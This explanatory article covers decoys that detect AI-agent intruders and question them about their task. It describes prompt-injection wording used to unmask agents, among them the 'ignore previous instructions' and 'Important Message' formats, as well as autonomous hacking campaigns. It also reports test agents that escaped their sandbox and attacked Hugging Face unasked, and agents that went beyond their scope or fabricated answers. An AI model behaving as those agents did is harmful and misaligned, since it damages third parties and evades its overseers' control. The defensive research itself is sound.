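# Honeypots that question AI agents: detecting autonomous intruders by asking about their task

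## What are these decoys, and what intruders are they meant to catch?

A honeypot is a decoy computer system or service that a defender puts on a network for intruders to find. It has no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. Some honeypots are now designed for AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal by repeatedly running software tools and reading the output. These honeypots offer to help the agent with its work, then ask what it is, what it is trying to do and where it is running. The contact itself raises the alarm, and the agent's answers add detail. Thinkst, a company that sells decoys, introduced one such product in its September 2026 post *Getting Agents to tell on themselves*.

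### Honeypots and canaries

The practice goes back at least to 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker who had broken into Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe the case in a report on detecting cyberattacks by AI agents. Without a decoy, a defender has to search for the intruder in the logs of systems that people use all day. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models, that a single log entry often holds too little information to tell an attack from ordinary work, and that piecing many entries together is slow and takes expertise. A decoy's log contains no ordinary work, so even one entry can be worth acting on.

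Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore expect "near-zero false positives" from honeypots inside a network. This expectation is based on the design rather than on measurement. It holds only if nothing harmless reaches the decoy by accident, and a company's own AI agents now might. Honeypots also can't detect an intruder who never touches them, so the same report recommends them as one layer of detection among several.

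Some honeypots are built to study attackers or keep them busy. A canary is a small decoy meant mainly to raise an alert when someone touches it. It may be a device on the network, a service, a document or a fake password. Thinkst says canaries attract attackers because they match what attackers are looking for: someone who wants access to a company's cloud account will try a cloud key found in a file, and someone who wants to understand the network will open a shared folder named "network_diagrams". The defender can also lead the intruder to the canary with a breadcrumb, which is a file or note on a real system that points to the decoy. A text file on an open file share is enough if it describes a useful-sounding service and gives its address.

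Honeypots differ in how much an intruder can do inside them. A low-interaction honeypot imitates a few features of a service, with almost nothing real behind them. Deutsche Telekom, which runs a large honeypot platform called T-Pot, compares it to a street on a film set where the doors open onto scaffolding. Simple requests get the expected reply, but more complex ones get a generic answer or an error message that doesn't fit the request, and the attacker soon leaves. These decoys are cheap and carry little risk because there is little to take over. A high-interaction honeypot is a real or nearly real system where the intruder can work freely while the defender records every step. It yields far more information but costs far more to run, and an attacker who gains control of it may be able to move into the real network. Medium-interaction honeypots lie between the two, with some working functions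 and restrictions on the rest.

Developers have tried to get realism without the risk by letting a language model write the decoy's replies. T-Pot includes two honeypots of this type, Galah for web requests and Beelzebub for remote logins. Deutsche Telekom is enthusiastic about both, but Bridges and colleagues are less so. They found only incremental progress in real deployments, where most of the traffic came from simple scripts that hardly justify the cost of a model, while skilled humans recognize the simulation. They think the right target for these honeypots is the automated attacker that can read and adapt, which means the AI agent.

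### How an AI agent attacks a network

A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a network, it needs a harness, the software that connects it to tools. The harness sends the model the operator's goal and a list of available tools, and the model writes a tool call, such as a command to scan a range of addresses. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's context, the text it works from at each step. The model then writes another tool call, and the cycle repeats until the model treats the goal as met, runs out of options or hits a limit.

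Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the record of one such attack from 7 May 2026. The agent ran DeepSeek in an open-source harness called Hermes Agent. It first tried to exploit a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded public attack code, used FOFA (a search engine for machines exposed to the internet) to list 84 Langflow installations, scanned them and found one running a vulnerable version. The attack failed because that installation lacked a setting the flaw depends on. DeepSeek's next output put the number of exploitable targets at "probably 0" and proposed searching for flaws with wider reach.

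The agent then surveyed ten families of software, compared the attack code available on GitHub and chose n8n, a popular program for automating office tasks. FOFA listed 25,209 n8n installations in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. Exploiting the flaw required a web form that let anyone upload a file, but the forms the agent found on one of the three asked for a login. The record ends after a scan of more than fifty further targets turned up no open form. Unit 42 found no operator input after the initial task.

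Each turn in that session depended on what a target had sent back, such as a version number, a login page or a missing setting. Whatever a target returns enters the model's context, so the target's owner writes part of what the model uses to choose its next move. Thinkst builds its case on this point, noting that agents pass "output that we control directly into their decision making loop". Human attackers also read what a decoy shows them, but an agent's model receives the operator's orders and the target's reply in the same form, as text in one context, and only the model's training and the harness's design keep them apart. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by planting text meant to make the model follow the writer's instructions. A questioning decoy can make a smaller request by presenting itself as a service with a form to fill in.

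An agent can also give a target's text less weight than the target's owner intended. In *When AI Agents Go Off Script*, written for the security company Darktrace, Bazalgette (2026) observes that a person who sees a "permission denied" message generally understands both the technical barrier and the social meaning behind it. An agent may take the message only as evidence that one method has failed, and try another. Darktrace sells monitoring software, and the article offers an argument, not an experiment. But the n8n session fits the argument well, because login pages led the agent to try other targets rather than end its search.

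The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that many agents use to connect to tools and data. An MCP server offers a set of tools, and a harness that connects to it can present those tools to the model. The operator in the DeepSeek campaign had added an MCP server that let the agent search FOFA, prepare vulnerability scans and turn plain-language requests into FOFA queries. Defenders can also use MCP to set bait. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there* (2026) describes a decoy entry for the configuration files in which coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor list their MCP servers. An agent that reads the file and connects to the server in the decoy entry sets off an alert.

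Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that AI agents use to find each other and exchange tasks. While MCP connects an agent to a tool, A2A connects it to another agent, which publishes a description of what it can do and takes requests from others. Requests for more information are a normal part of these exchanges, so A2A is a good cover for a decoy that asks questions. Thinkst sells a decoy that uses A2A and another that uses a web interface the company designed itself.

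### Whose agents turn up

The operator behind the DeepSeek session was a Chinese-speaking hacker, based in Zhuhai according to Unit 42, who sent the agent orders through Telegram. When told to start a file server, the agent exposed the operator's whole home directory to the internet, including keys, target lists and the agent's session records, which is how the researchers could read the logs. They published their findings on 30 July 2026, according to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*.

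The agent did not break into anything. The operator did the confirmed damage by hand, taking data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler and running commands on 11 servers with the Marimo notebook software. Unit 42 argues that the agent failed only narrowly, because of how particular targets were configured. The logs support this for the targets it tried, though Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. The agent searched the open internet for particular products, so a fake n8n installation with an open upload form would have matched its search, but it would never have reached a canary deep inside a company's network.

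A laboratory's agent can also escape during a test. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to have no route to the internet. According to OpenAI, agents running on these models escaped through a flaw in an internal software store, starting on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their test problems, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. No one had told them to attack Hugging Face. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions.

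The account of the cause comes largely from OpenAI. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate 91-page analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), they did so at OpenAI's request and looked only at events between 7 and 13 July.

The last kind of intruder is an agent that the organisation installed itself. Companies give agents broad access to a laptop or a set of servers for coding, administration or data analysis, and an agent may go further than anyone intended. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys outside the scope of every authorised agent, so that contact with one shows that an agent has exceeded its scope. An outside attacker may have taken over the agent, an employee may have reconfigured it, or the agent may be pursuing its task in a way nobody approved.

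Despite the warnings, clear public cases of an agent wandering through its owner's network are hard to find. The closest is one that Elastic, a security monitoring company, reconstructed from a developer's Mac. On 23 July 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was running with flags that let it skip requests for human approval. Programs running under it sent a username and password to a temporary web address, opened a tunnel that made a service on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed a background job to keep the tunnel alive. This resembles both an intrusion and a developer using an agent to maintain a private dashboard, and Elastic does not conclude which it was. Because the activity centred on one laptop, it is weak evidence of how agents behave when they encounter unfamiliar machines.

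Mann reported in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* that an internal agent at Meta acted without approval, and that employees could then see company and user data they weren't authorized to see. Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". This was a failure of permissions, so a decoy on the network would probably have recorded nothing.

A test described in Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) comes closer to what a decoy relies on, which is an agent following a pointer it has found. Researchers collected 8,265 files that websites publish for language models and found that 120 of them pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. They registered a handful of the names and put up harmless packages that reported back when run. The first report came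 from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes were among the agents involved. These were companies' own agents, and they followed pointers in text files to places their owners had never vetted. A breadcrumb leads an agent to a decoy in the same way. Tracebit, another seller of canaries, warns that coding agents read everything within reach, including canaries.

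### What the defender wants to know

A defender may want a decoy's alert to show that something touched the decoy, whether the visitor is a language model, and what the visitor is trying to do.

The decoy logs the time, source address and request of each connection, which proves there was contact whatever the visitor claims about itself. This record is often enough to justify cutting off the machine the connection came from.

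A honeypot's operator has to infer whether a visitor is a language model. Bridges and colleagues divide attackers into scripted bots, agents built on language models, and humans, and a single request for a web page can look the same from all three. Their later behavior can differ. A script runs its fixed routine and stops when that doesn't fit, whereas the DeepSeek agent gave up on one product and chose another within the same session. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, had already identified an autonomous agent system from a record of more than 17,000 events, but the company did not know which model was behind it. It considered a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. The model mainly responsible turned out to be an unreleased research model in another company's test.

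Purpose is the hardest to establish from outside, and the right response depends on it. If the agent belongs to a criminal, the defender needs to shut it out and replace stolen credentials. If it belongs to a laboratory, the defender needs to tell the laboratory quickly, because only the laboratory can stop the run. An organisation that catches its own agent can end the task and narrow the agent's permissions. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it when OpenAI got in touch on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. A truthful answer to a plain question about the agents' task might have pointed to a laboratory's test much sooner. No decoy asked them, so it is unknown whether they would have answered truthfully.

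## How can a decoy tell a language model from a script or a person?

In autumn 2024, Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, put decoy servers on the open internet to find out whether AI agents were already among the attackers there (*LLM Agent Honeypot*, 2024). To distinguish agents from scripts and people, the decoys asked visitors questions and timed their replies. A script can't answer a question written in plain English, and a person needs time to read it and type a reply, but a language model can answer within a second or two.

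*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) dates honeypots for AI agents to late 2024, when Palisade's honeypot appeared at about the same time as Mantis, a decoy that plants text to make an attacking agent sabotage itself. This history comes from people who worked on the two projects.

### Planting a question in a fake server

Reworr and Volkov modified Cowrie, an open-source honeypot that imitates a server reachable through SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to a remote machine and running commands. They made it advertise a vulnerable version of the SSH software and changed its default users and replies to make it harder to recognize as a honeypot. They ran it on ten internet addresses in several countries, used domain names that suggested government defence work, and got the servers listed on Shodan and Censys, two search engines that hackers use to find exposed machines.

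Before the launch, they tested different wordings on their own agents. The well-known "ignore previous instructions" worked less often than the "Important Message" format, which they adapted from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. An Important Message leaves the agent's task in place and adds one small request to complete first, written as if it came from the agent's own user.

Agents also complied less often when asked for their system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which is what a defender would most like to read. Reworr and Volkov therefore used two steps. The decoy first tried to give the visitor a new, harmless goal, and asked for the original instructions only if the visitor accepted it.

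Palisade put the injected text in the login banner, in the output of common commands, and in some files a visitor could open. The banner contained a note from "Sam" to "LLM" asking the model to return the command "cat8193" before continuing its task. Another text appeared in the output of uname, a command that intruders often run to identify the system. It mentioned a secret command that needed a key, which was the name of the first US president. A visitor who typed the command with "Washington" got congratulations and a request for a poem about its "initial purpose and goals on this server". Palisade was therefore already using a decoy to ask intruders about their task in 2024, although through planted orders rather than a service that needed the information.

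### Ruling out scripts and people

A typical attack script checks replies only for patterns its author expected. A sentence about a US president matches none of them, so the script carries on with its next command. Palisade Research's *LLM Honeypot Explainer* gives an even simpler question, "What sound do cats make?", which anyone who understands English can easily answer but a program with no routine for answering questions cannot.

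A human intruder understands the planted text but has no reason to obey it, because it is addressed to a language model and reveals that the server is a trap. Some people will still play along, out of curiosity or to spoil the data, and according to the explainer, people pretending to be a model can pass as one.

Response time is meant to distinguish language models from people. In Palisade's tests with agents running GPT-4o, the agents took about as long to respond to injected text as to ordinary output. A person should take longer, because they have to read the unexpected text, work out how to respond and type the answer. The first version of the paper put the agents' typical response time at under 1.5 seconds, and the January 2025 revision used a threshold of 1.7 seconds.

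A fast reply shows that nobody was typing by hand, but it doesn't distinguish a language model from a script unless the decoy also asks its question. About 96 percent of all interactions with the honeypot took place within 1.5 seconds, and almost all of this traffic came from ordinary scripts.

The threshold also reflects the models of 2024. GPT-4o starts its answer at once, but a model that reasons at length before each command can easily take longer than 1.7 seconds, and the decoy would mistake it for a person. An agent's operator could also add a delay on purpose, though this would slow the attack on each of thousands of targets. A script could likewise be mistaken for a model. Palisade published examples of its injected text, so a prankster could write a script that recognizes them and sends back the right answers in milliseconds.

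An agent that works through a script doesn't fit neatly into the division between language models, scripts and people. The DeepSeek agent, for example, used a script to scan dozens of n8n installations in one go. The target of such a scan receives the script's requests, and text planted in the target's reply reaches the model only if the script copies that text into its output. Many scanners output just a version number or a yes or no.

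### Eight candidates in eight million attempts

Reworr and Volkov called a visitor a "potential" AI agent if it responded to the injected text and "confirmed" if it also responded fast enough. In October 2024, after a trial of a few weeks, they reported 813,202 attempts and six potential agents. Their revised paper covers about three months and reports 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents.

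Two of the sessions show how much the label depends on timing. In one, the visitor followed the injected instruction and averaged 1.6 seconds per command, which is under the revised threshold but slightly over the earlier figure of 1.5 seconds. The decoy then tried to get the visitor's system prompt and failed. In the other, the visitor also complied but often left more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought this visitor was probably a person who chose to go along with the request, but said it might have been a slow agent.

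The project kept collecting data. Dropzone AI, a security company, cited a 2025 count of more than 12.4 million interactions, with nine visitors that had responded to injected text and three confirmed agents. In December 2025, the public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, three of which were confirmed.

| Reading | Attempts | Potential agents | Potential agents per million attempts |
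|---|---|---|---|
| Reworr and Volkov, October 2024 | 813,202 | 6 | 7.4 |
| Reworr and Volkov, January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Dropzone AI, 2025 | over 12.4 million | 9 | 0.7 |
| Palisade Research, December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 0.8 |

Six of the first eight candidates appeared within the first tenth of the attempts. The honeypot may have attracted curious visitors at the start because it was new and unusual, or the ratio of candidates to attempts may mean little because scripts make nearly all the attempts and their volume varies for unrelated reasons. Either explanation seems more likely than real attackers abandoning agents after the first weeks. With so few candidates, chance could also explain much of the pattern.

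The dashboard's list of addresses weakens the count further, because all 14 detections came from seven addresses. One address in Thailand accounts for four detections, and two almost adjacent addresses, which the dashboard places in India, account for another six. The 14 detections could therefore be the work of six or seven operators. None of the repeat visitors passed the timing test. The three confirmed agents came from addresses in Hong Kong, Poland and Singapore that each appear only once.

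The honeypot must also have missed agents. Any agent that read the planted text and ignored it was counted as a script, and Pasquini and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models to resist such text. The servers were a small and unremarkable part of the internet, so a capable attacker with an agent might not have bothered with them. Reworr and Volkov add that attackers often use AI for narrower jobs, such as finding software flaws, which an SSH decoy would never record. The figure of eight may therefore be too high, because some of the candidates were people, or too low, because some agents went undetected.

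### The base-rate problem

Eight agents in 8.13 million attempts is about one in a million. When agents are this rare, even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a test catches every agent and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 other attempts. Over 8.13 million attempts, it would raise about 81 false alarms and 8 correct ones, so only 9 percent of its alarms would be correct.

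The general rule uses three quantities. Let *p* be the share of attempts that come from agents, *d* the share of agents the test catches, and *f* the share of other attempts it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are genuine is then

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If *p* is one in a million, *d* is 1 and *f* is one in 100,000, about 9 percent of alarms are genuine. For half of them to be genuine, *f* would have to fall to about one in a million, the same as *p*.

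Adding a second test helps if it removes the mistakes the first one makes. Palisade's timing test removes people. If the 81 false alarms in the example came from people who played along, the timing test would remove most of them. If they came from scripts that had somehow triggered the first test, about 78 would remain, because 96 percent of all traffic was fast enough to pass. The honeypot therefore depends almost entirely on its questions to tell a language model from a script.

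The calculation assumes that the eight candidates were agents, which nobody has established. A test that wrongly flags one attempt in a million would produce about eight alarms from this traffic even if it contained no agents. Reworr and Volkov do not report a measured false-alarm rate. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million, they would need to run the test on about three million attempts known not to come from agents and get no false alarms.

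The argument for the detections has to rest on how the test works. An ordinary script is unlikely to type "Washington" after a command it wasn't written to handle. But a person could easily do it, so the three confirmed sessions deserve more weight than the other 11.

These numbers come from the open internet of 2024 and 2025. The dashboard's count ends before the DeepSeek campaign and the attack on Hugging Face, both in 2026, so it is a poor guide to how common agents are now. If agents made up one attempt in 10,000, the same imperfect test would give about 813 genuine alarms for 81 false ones. False alarms are also less of a problem for a canary inside a company's network. If ten visitors a year touch it, a test that is wrong once in 100,000 times will almost never raise a false alarm.

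### Judging a visitor by its behaviour

Mario Candela tried a similar idea on the web with Beelzebub, the honeypot framework that T-Pot uses for remote logins. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news aggregator for software developers, he set up a fake website with injected text addressed to AI agents and bait that a visitor had to understand to use, such as fake credentials in HTML comments, the notes in a page's source code that a browser doesn't display. Within hours the decoy had logged 58 requests in 19 minutes from a single exit node of Tor, a network that hides where its users are connecting from.

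Candela concluded that an AI agent was behind the requests. The visitor had switched between curl (a command-line program for fetching web pages), Python and software that identified itself as a browser. It had picked the fake credentials out of the comments and changed its approach partway through. Its requests also came in bursts, with what the summary calls "sawtooth" timing. An agent could well produce this pattern by pausing after each burst while the model chooses its next step.

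Each of these signs has other explanations. A human tester also changes tools and tactics, and a program can search page comments for anything that looks like a password. A visitor can give any name for its software. A script that pauses between batches to avoid attention would show a similar rhythm. Many people share a Tor exit node, so the 58 requests may have come from more than one visitor.

Together, the signs make it plausible that the intruder was an agent, and a change of plan after finding credentials is stronger evidence than any single sign. Candela's proposed framework combines bait that requires understanding, analysis of behaviour, and prompt injection, but the evidence reported for this capture comes from the bait and the behaviour. The summary lists no reply to the injected text, which would have been much harder to explain without an agent.

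Decoys can also use timing in very different ways. The Tor visitor averaged about one request every 20 seconds over the whole session. Applied to that average, Palisade's test would have classified the visitor as a person. Candela looked instead at the pattern of bursts and pauses and concluded the opposite.

### Drosera's registration notice

Rod Trent takes a stricter view of behavioural evidence. *Let's Build Together* (Trent, 2026) introduced Drosera, a free, open-source honeypot for websites. Every page it serves contains a notice asking automated visitors to register before they index, summarize or act on the site's content. Visitors register by requesting a particular address that includes a ticket. The notice also asks them to say in one sentence what they are working on, and to send it in a header, a labelled line that accompanies a web request.

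Drosera creates a different, cryptographically signed ticket for each visitor, so the server can check that it issued the ticket and match the registration to the earlier visit. Most human readers never notice the request, because it sits in a hidden block and a line at the foot of the page. Trent expects ordinary crawlers to collect the page's links and move on, while an agent reads the request and may comply. Once a visitor complies, Drosera leads it into an endless series of generated filler pages.

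Drosera scores each visitor separately on whether it is automated, whether a language model controls it, and whether it means harm. Request rates, regular timing and a failure to load images count only towards the automation score. Drosera labels a visitor an agent only after it shows that it has understood the notice or identifies itself as an agent. In Trent's demonstration, a crawler and a vulnerability scanner are plainly automated, but both score zero for control by a language model.

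Under this rule, the Tor visitor's changing tools and bursts of requests would have shown only that it was an automated client. The rule makes sense given the base-rate problem, because scripts make up nearly all hostile traffic and behavioural signs are the ones that scripts most often share with agents. But Drosera will miss any agent that can be identified only by its behaviour.

Trent overstates the case in calling a returned ticket "closer to a proof" than a heuristic. The notice prints the registration address in full, and some crawlers request anything in a page that looks like an address, even if it is not a link. Such a program would return a valid ticket without understanding the notice. A sensible sentence about the visitor's work is better evidence, because the visitor has to compose it.

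Palisade's tests differ in the same way. A program could copy "cat8193" from the banner, but "Washington" appears nowhere in the text that asks for it, and the poem requires the visitor to write something new. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026), a small test on a personal website that April, used this difference in its scoring. Instructions hidden on the site in white text one pixel high told agents to request a certain address and add a code from the instructions and their own name. A request with only the code counted as partial confirmation that the visitor was an agent, and full confirmation required the name as well.

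Trent acknowledges that Drosera has had little testing. He had no collection of real agent traffic to tune the signal weights on, so he set each weight by reasoning about what else could cause the signal. He has only rough ideas about which bait works on agents that operate a browser, since they see the displayed page and may miss text in its source. Drosera also mislabels people who browse with JavaScript turned off as automated. However, their score for control by a language model stays at zero, and the default response is to log the visit and let them through.

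Trent sees no likely way to identify an agent that reads a page carefully but follows none of its instructions. That agent looks the same to the server as a careful scraper, a program that copies pages without understanding them.

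## How does a decoy that questions the intruder work?

Drosera places its registration request inside a website that appears to have another purpose. Thinkst's Agent Provocateur appears to exist only to help AI agents, so it can ask its questions openly. Thinkst released it in September 2026 as a new setting for the decoy devices it already sold, along with a second version that uses the A2A protocol.

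### From web server to questionnaire

The defender picks Agent Provocateur from a list of "personalities", the roles a Thinkst device can play on a network, and the device then runs a web server. An agent exploring the network finds the server as it would any other machine, and the agent's harness fetches the front page.

The page explains what the service does and how to use it. It also points to an API, a set of web addresses where programs can send structured requests. According to Thinkst, the agent can use this API to contact several "subagents", including an environmental support agent and a result validator. A subagent is normally an agent that handles one part of a larger job, but the decoy uses these to disguise its questions.

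Each role gives the service a natural reason to ask for something different. A support agent can ask which machine and account a visitor is using, because it needs to know this to help with the visitor's environment. A validator needs results to check, so an agent that wants its findings confirmed has to submit them, which shows the defender what it has collected.

The service asks many questions by default and returns enough feedback between them to keep the agent responding. The feedback matters because an agent drops an approach that seems unproductive, as the DeepSeek agent did with Langflow. A reply that reports progress and asks for one more detail gives the agent a reason to make another request.

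### Why the decoy needs no model

Thinkst describes Agent Provocateur as "a stateless service pretending to be backed by a model". A stateless server keeps no memory of earlier requests, but the visiting agent can keep track of the conversation. In one simple design, each reply contains the next question and the address where the agent should send its answer. The agent's context holds the exchange so far, so the server needs only a fixed reply for each address and a log of what arrives.

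The visitor's model interprets the server's instructions, works out how to find the information and formats the answer as requested. If the server replies "Environment profile accepted, one further check required", the model can take this as a response to what it just sent, even though the server would have sent the same reply to a line of nonsense.

Thinkst invented the service Agent Provocateur presents and its interface, so an agent has nothing to compare the replies with. Galah and Beelzebub, the two honeypots in T-Pot that use a language model, are harder to make convincing because they imitate software that attackers already know, and someone who types a familiar command has a good idea of what the output should look like.

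The decoy is cheap to run because it doesn't use a model. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) makes this point about the company's own traps. The defender pays no model fees, while the attacker pays for every step its agent spends on them. The intruder also can't manipulate a fixed service through prompt injection, since the service has no model.

Because its questions are fixed, the decoy can't follow up on an agent's answers. If an agent mentions a second machine it has broken into, a human interviewer would ask about that machine, but the decoy moves on to its next question. If the agent asks a question, it gets another stock reply, and after a few of those the agent might leave. Thinkst says other companies could easily build something similar on their own infrastructure. That seems right for the server, which is an ordinary web application, but writing questions that agents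 will keep answering is probably harder.

### What a defender can do with the answers

Thinkst has published four examples of the more probing questions. Only one is about the future, asking what actions the agent is planning next and against which systems. If the agent answers truthfully, the security team can start with the systems it names, checking them for signs of entry, changing the passwords that protect them, or cutting them off from the network before the agent reaches them.

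The decoy also asks for the username the agent is running under. The defender can disable that account and search for its other logins, which may reveal more compromised machines. The type of account is also a clue to how the intruder got in. An account that exists only to run a web application suggests a break-in through that application, while a developer's personal account could mean that someone stole the developer's password or that the intruder is the developer's own coding agent.

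The decoy also asks for a MAC address, the identifier of a machine's network adapter. The decoy already has the network address each connection came from, but laptops often change theirs, and several machines can share one. A MAC address usually lasts longer, so the defender can look it up in the company's equipment list or in the records of the system that assigns network addresses. Routers don't pass MAC addresses on, so the decoy can get one without asking only if the visitor is on the same local segment. The question is therefore most useful for visitors from elsewhere in the network.

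In the last example, the decoy asks for the fingerprint of the machine's SSH host key. A server that accepts SSH logins presents this key to everyone who connects, so they can check that they have reached the right machine. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the key. A defender can check whether the answer matches the fingerprint of any of the company's own servers. This won't always identify the machine, because many laptops don't accept SSH logins and have no host key, and servers copied from the same disk image may share one. In Thinkst's example, the agent answered with a key that didn't exist.

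The agent's answers about its machine can also suggest that it is working from outside the network, even when its connection comes from a server inside. An attacker may run the harness on their own computer and send its traffic through a compromised server, so the connection shows only that server's address. But if the agent finds its username by running a command where the harness is, it reports an account on the attacker's computer, which would not match anything in the company's records.

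### The A2A version

Thinkst's A2A personality asks for the same kinds of information through a public protocol. Zahid and Linn (2026), in *Vibe Coding A2A*, note that A2A requests travel over HTTP, which web pages also use. Each agent publishes a description of itself, called an "agent card", at a standard address, so a visitor that knows the protocol can find the decoy's card without reading a specially written web page.

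Questions are ordinary in A2A, and the protocol has a status for a task that can't continue until the requester supplies more information. As Unit 42 points out, the two agents may belong to different organisations, so explaining its task to an unfamiliar agent would be normal for a visitor used to A2A.

An agent needs some knowledge of A2A to use this version. If its harness has no A2A tool, the model has to write correctly formatted requests itself. Agent Provocateur is easier to use, because any agent that can fetch a web page and send a form can follow its instructions. But A2A has a public specification, so a suspicious agent can check whether the service behaves as the protocol requires.

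The alerts also differ. An Agent Provocateur alert contains the agent's answers, including its identity, its goal and what it has interacted with before. An alert from the A2A version contains the data from every call the agent made to the service, so a defender may learn something from how the agent words its opening request, before the decoy has asked anything.

### Leading agents to the decoy

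An agent that scans the whole network should find the decoy on its own, but one that stays on a single machine and reads files might never find it. Thinkst's *Breadcrumb Agent Enrolment* explains how to reach such an agent with a breadcrumb that looks like an onboarding document for AI agents.

The suggested locations make the file look like part of the company's security software. On a Linux machine the file could be saved as "/etc/security-agent/agent-onboarding.txt", and on a Mac it could go in a hidden folder under the user's name. A defender can also put it among real onboarding documents on a file share, or save it as SKILL.md in a fake code repository. Coding agents look for files with that name because those files contain instructions for particular tasks. If the file share is a decoy too, an agent can set off one alert by opening the share and another by following the file to the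 questioning service.

The document also helps to explain why the service exists. A machine offering free help to any agent would be strange on a company network, but it makes more sense to an agent that has just read a notice about how agents enrol there. Thinkst says that agents which find a breadcrumb "tend to investigate" the service, though it gives no figures for how often.

Thinkst advises customers to run either version on a dedicated device. Thinkst's other decoys imitate ordinary equipment such as file servers, and a real file server wouldn't also offer to help AI agents. If attackers learned to recognise the questioning service, they would know that any other decoy on the same device was fake.

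### An illustrated session

The following session is an invented illustration. It follows the sequence Thinkst describes, but the network, the wording and the answers are fictional.

An attacker logs in to a company's build server, the machine that assembles its software, and starts an agent told to find backups of the customer database. While listing files, the agent opens an onboarding document that describes an agent support service and gives its address. The agent had planned to scan the network, but it fetches the service's front page instead. The service is a decoy. It logs the time and the build server's address, and the security team gets an alert.

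The decoy page offers help with finding systems and checking results, and directs visitors to the environmental support agent, which first asks for their goal. The intruding AI agent replies that it is looking for database backups and has access to one build server. The decoy stores the answer and sends a stock reply saying that it has accepted the request but needs details of the environment before it can suggest suitable systems.

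Next the decoy asks for a username. The agent runs a command to find it and sends back "svc-build", then does the same for the MAC address. When the decoy asks for the SSH fingerprint, the agent makes up a string of the right length instead of running a command. The decoy thanks it and asks what it plans to do next. The agent answers that it will try the file server fs-02, using a password it found in a build script. The decoy invites it to return to the result validator with whatever it finds, and the agent moves on to fs-02.

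The security team finds that the MAC address belongs to the build server and the account exists, but the fingerprint matches no machine in the company. The team disconnects the build server, disables the account, changes the password in the build script and examines the logs of fs-02. The alert alone would have justified disconnecting the build server, but the team learned about the password and the next target from the agent's answers. An investigation of the build server might have taken hours to find either.

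### "100% of the time"

Thinkst says it tested Agent Provocateur with "a host of open and frontier models" on internal ranges (practice networks for attack tests) that had multiple servers and targets. It says agents tripped over the decoys "100% of the time".

The announcement doesn't name the models or give the number of runs. It also doesn't specify the agents' orders, how long they had, how many real machines surrounded the decoy or whether breadcrumbs pointed to it. Each of these could change the result. For example, an agent ordered to examine every machine on a network of ten will almost certainly reach the decoy, while one looking for a particular file on a network of thousands might finish without seeing it.

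The number of runs matters even when every run has the same outcome. Suppose the runs are independent and carried out under the same conditions. If all *n* of them end in contact, the lowest true contact rate that is still consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence is

0.05^(1/*n*).

For 10 runs this is about 74 percent, so a decoy that missed a quarter of agents could still produce a perfect score. For 300 runs it is about 99 percent.

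"Trip over" is also ambiguous, since Thinkst may mean that every agent connected to the decoy or that every agent answered its questions. If it means they connected, the figure shows that the agents found the web server but is little evidence of whether asking questions works, because an ordinary decoy in the same place might have done equally well. To find out, Thinkst would need to compare the two on the same range and report separately how many agents connected, how many answered a question and how many finished the questionnaire.

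Thinkst promised a follow-up post about its range and the A2A service. On 20 November 2026, the original announcement was still the newest entry in its blog archive (Thinkst, 2026), so Thinkst had not published the details more than two months after the claim.

Tracebit, a competitor, makes a similar claim in *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, which covers 59 runs of an attack framework called ARTEX in Amazon's cloud, AWS. Every run touched a canary, most within five minutes. By the same calculation, this result is consistent with a true rate as low as 95 percent. It comes from one framework in one company's test environment, but it suggests that agents can reach decoys very reliably without any offer of help.

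Tracebit has also described its test range, in which each copy contains around 300 cloud resources and the most complex scenario imitates a pharmaceutical company. To test a decoy technique, Tracebit runs the same model with the same prompt and time limit, both with and without the technique, ten times per model. This design is partly a response to problems in earlier tests, in which some agents noticed that the AWS environment was fake, some used access that previous agents had left behind, and some completed attacks that the scoring software missed. Similar problems on Thinkst's range could have raised or lowered its figure, but outsiders cannot check whether they occurred.

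Thinkst also cites a Cloud Security Alliance paper that recommends deception and canaries as a short-term defence, and a talk at the 2026 Black Hat security conference in which OpenAI recommended deception. As Thinkst describes them, both endorse decoys in general but don't show that questions improve a decoy.

### DecoyOps: questions inside the bait

DecoyOps, another commercial decoy service, asks for much the same information but puts its request inside a bait file. The file might look like AWS credentials, a database backup or instructions for a coding agent. It can produce three separate signals.

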